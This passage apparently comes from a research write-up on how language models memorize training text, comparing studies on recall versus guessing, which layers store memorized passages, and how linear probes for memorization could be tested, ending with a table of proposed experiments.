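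This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't establish that guessing and recall are different mechanisms. The rule for "guessed" depends on repetition within the text, and repeated text produces diagonal lines in the attention grids. The networks could therefore sort these passages by detecting repetition alone. Giving the networks repetitive passages that the model failed to memorize would help check this.

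Dentan and colleagues also conclude that the number of copies of a passage doesn't change how a model memorizes it. But under the old division, their networks correctly identified 77% of recited passages, when guessing would have given 25%. Either the number of copies affects the attention weights, or passages with many copies tend to be different kinds of text.

Eichin and colleagues found that training on other text kept overwriting what Pythia had learned about recited passages, but mostly didn't affect recollected ones. This may be why the model needs many copies of recited passages to memorize them. The finding is compatible with that of Dentan and colleagues, because a model could retrieve two passages in the same way even if one was harder to retain.

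The studies conflict on where recall happens. Dentan and colleagues link guessing to early layers and recall to the last layers, and suggest that earlier work pointed to early layers because its passages included a lot of code. Eichin and colleagues removed code and repetitive text but still found the strongest effects of memorization in early layers. Perhaps models store passages in early layers and use later layers to produce the words, but neither study tested this.

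### What this means for probes

If recall has its own mechanism, a probe could in principle detect recall alone. Its responses to copying or stock phrases would then be errors, which better training examples should reduce.

If recall and ordinary prediction share a process in the model, a probe that scores high on both a recited speech and a well-known fact could be detecting that process accurately, but it would be wrong to call the process "memorization". Only the model's training history would then distinguish the speech from the fact, so a researcher would need a reference model, as for ω.

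*Reason to Rote* suggests that each memory is a small exception in different neurons. If so, memorized passages may have no common direction for a linear probe to find. That would explain why Rupa and Andy's probe found no signal shared by five planted secrets, although the model had learned them all.

If there are several mechanisms, each should have its own label. Suppose that 70% of the passages labeled "memorized" are recalled and 30% are guessed, and that a probe detects every recalled passage but none of the guessed ones. With no false alarms on the controls, its balanced accuracy is (70 + 100) / 2, or 85%. That score could be mistaken for that of a good but slightly noisy probe that detects both types. Reporting the score for each type separately would show that the probe detects only recall.

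Three experiments would help to tell these possibilities apart:

| Experiment | Recall has its own mechanism | Recall is confident ordinary prediction | Several mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare recited tokens with equally confident tokens from text the model never trained on | A probe can separate them | A probe can't, if the texts are otherwise alike | A probe can separate some types |
| Train a probe on one type of memorized text and test it on another | It still works | It works, but also responds to other confident predictions | It fails on the other type |
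| Suppress what the probe detects | Only recitation gets worse | All confident predictions get worse | Only one type of recitation gets worse |

Comparing tokens that the model predicts with equal confidence is probably the most informative test, and Hubble's withheld passages make it practical. If a quarter of the recited tokens can be predicted without memorization, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, a probe trained on every token in a recited passage will learn partly from ordinary predictions. A researcher could use Hubble's standard models to identify those tokens and leave them out.
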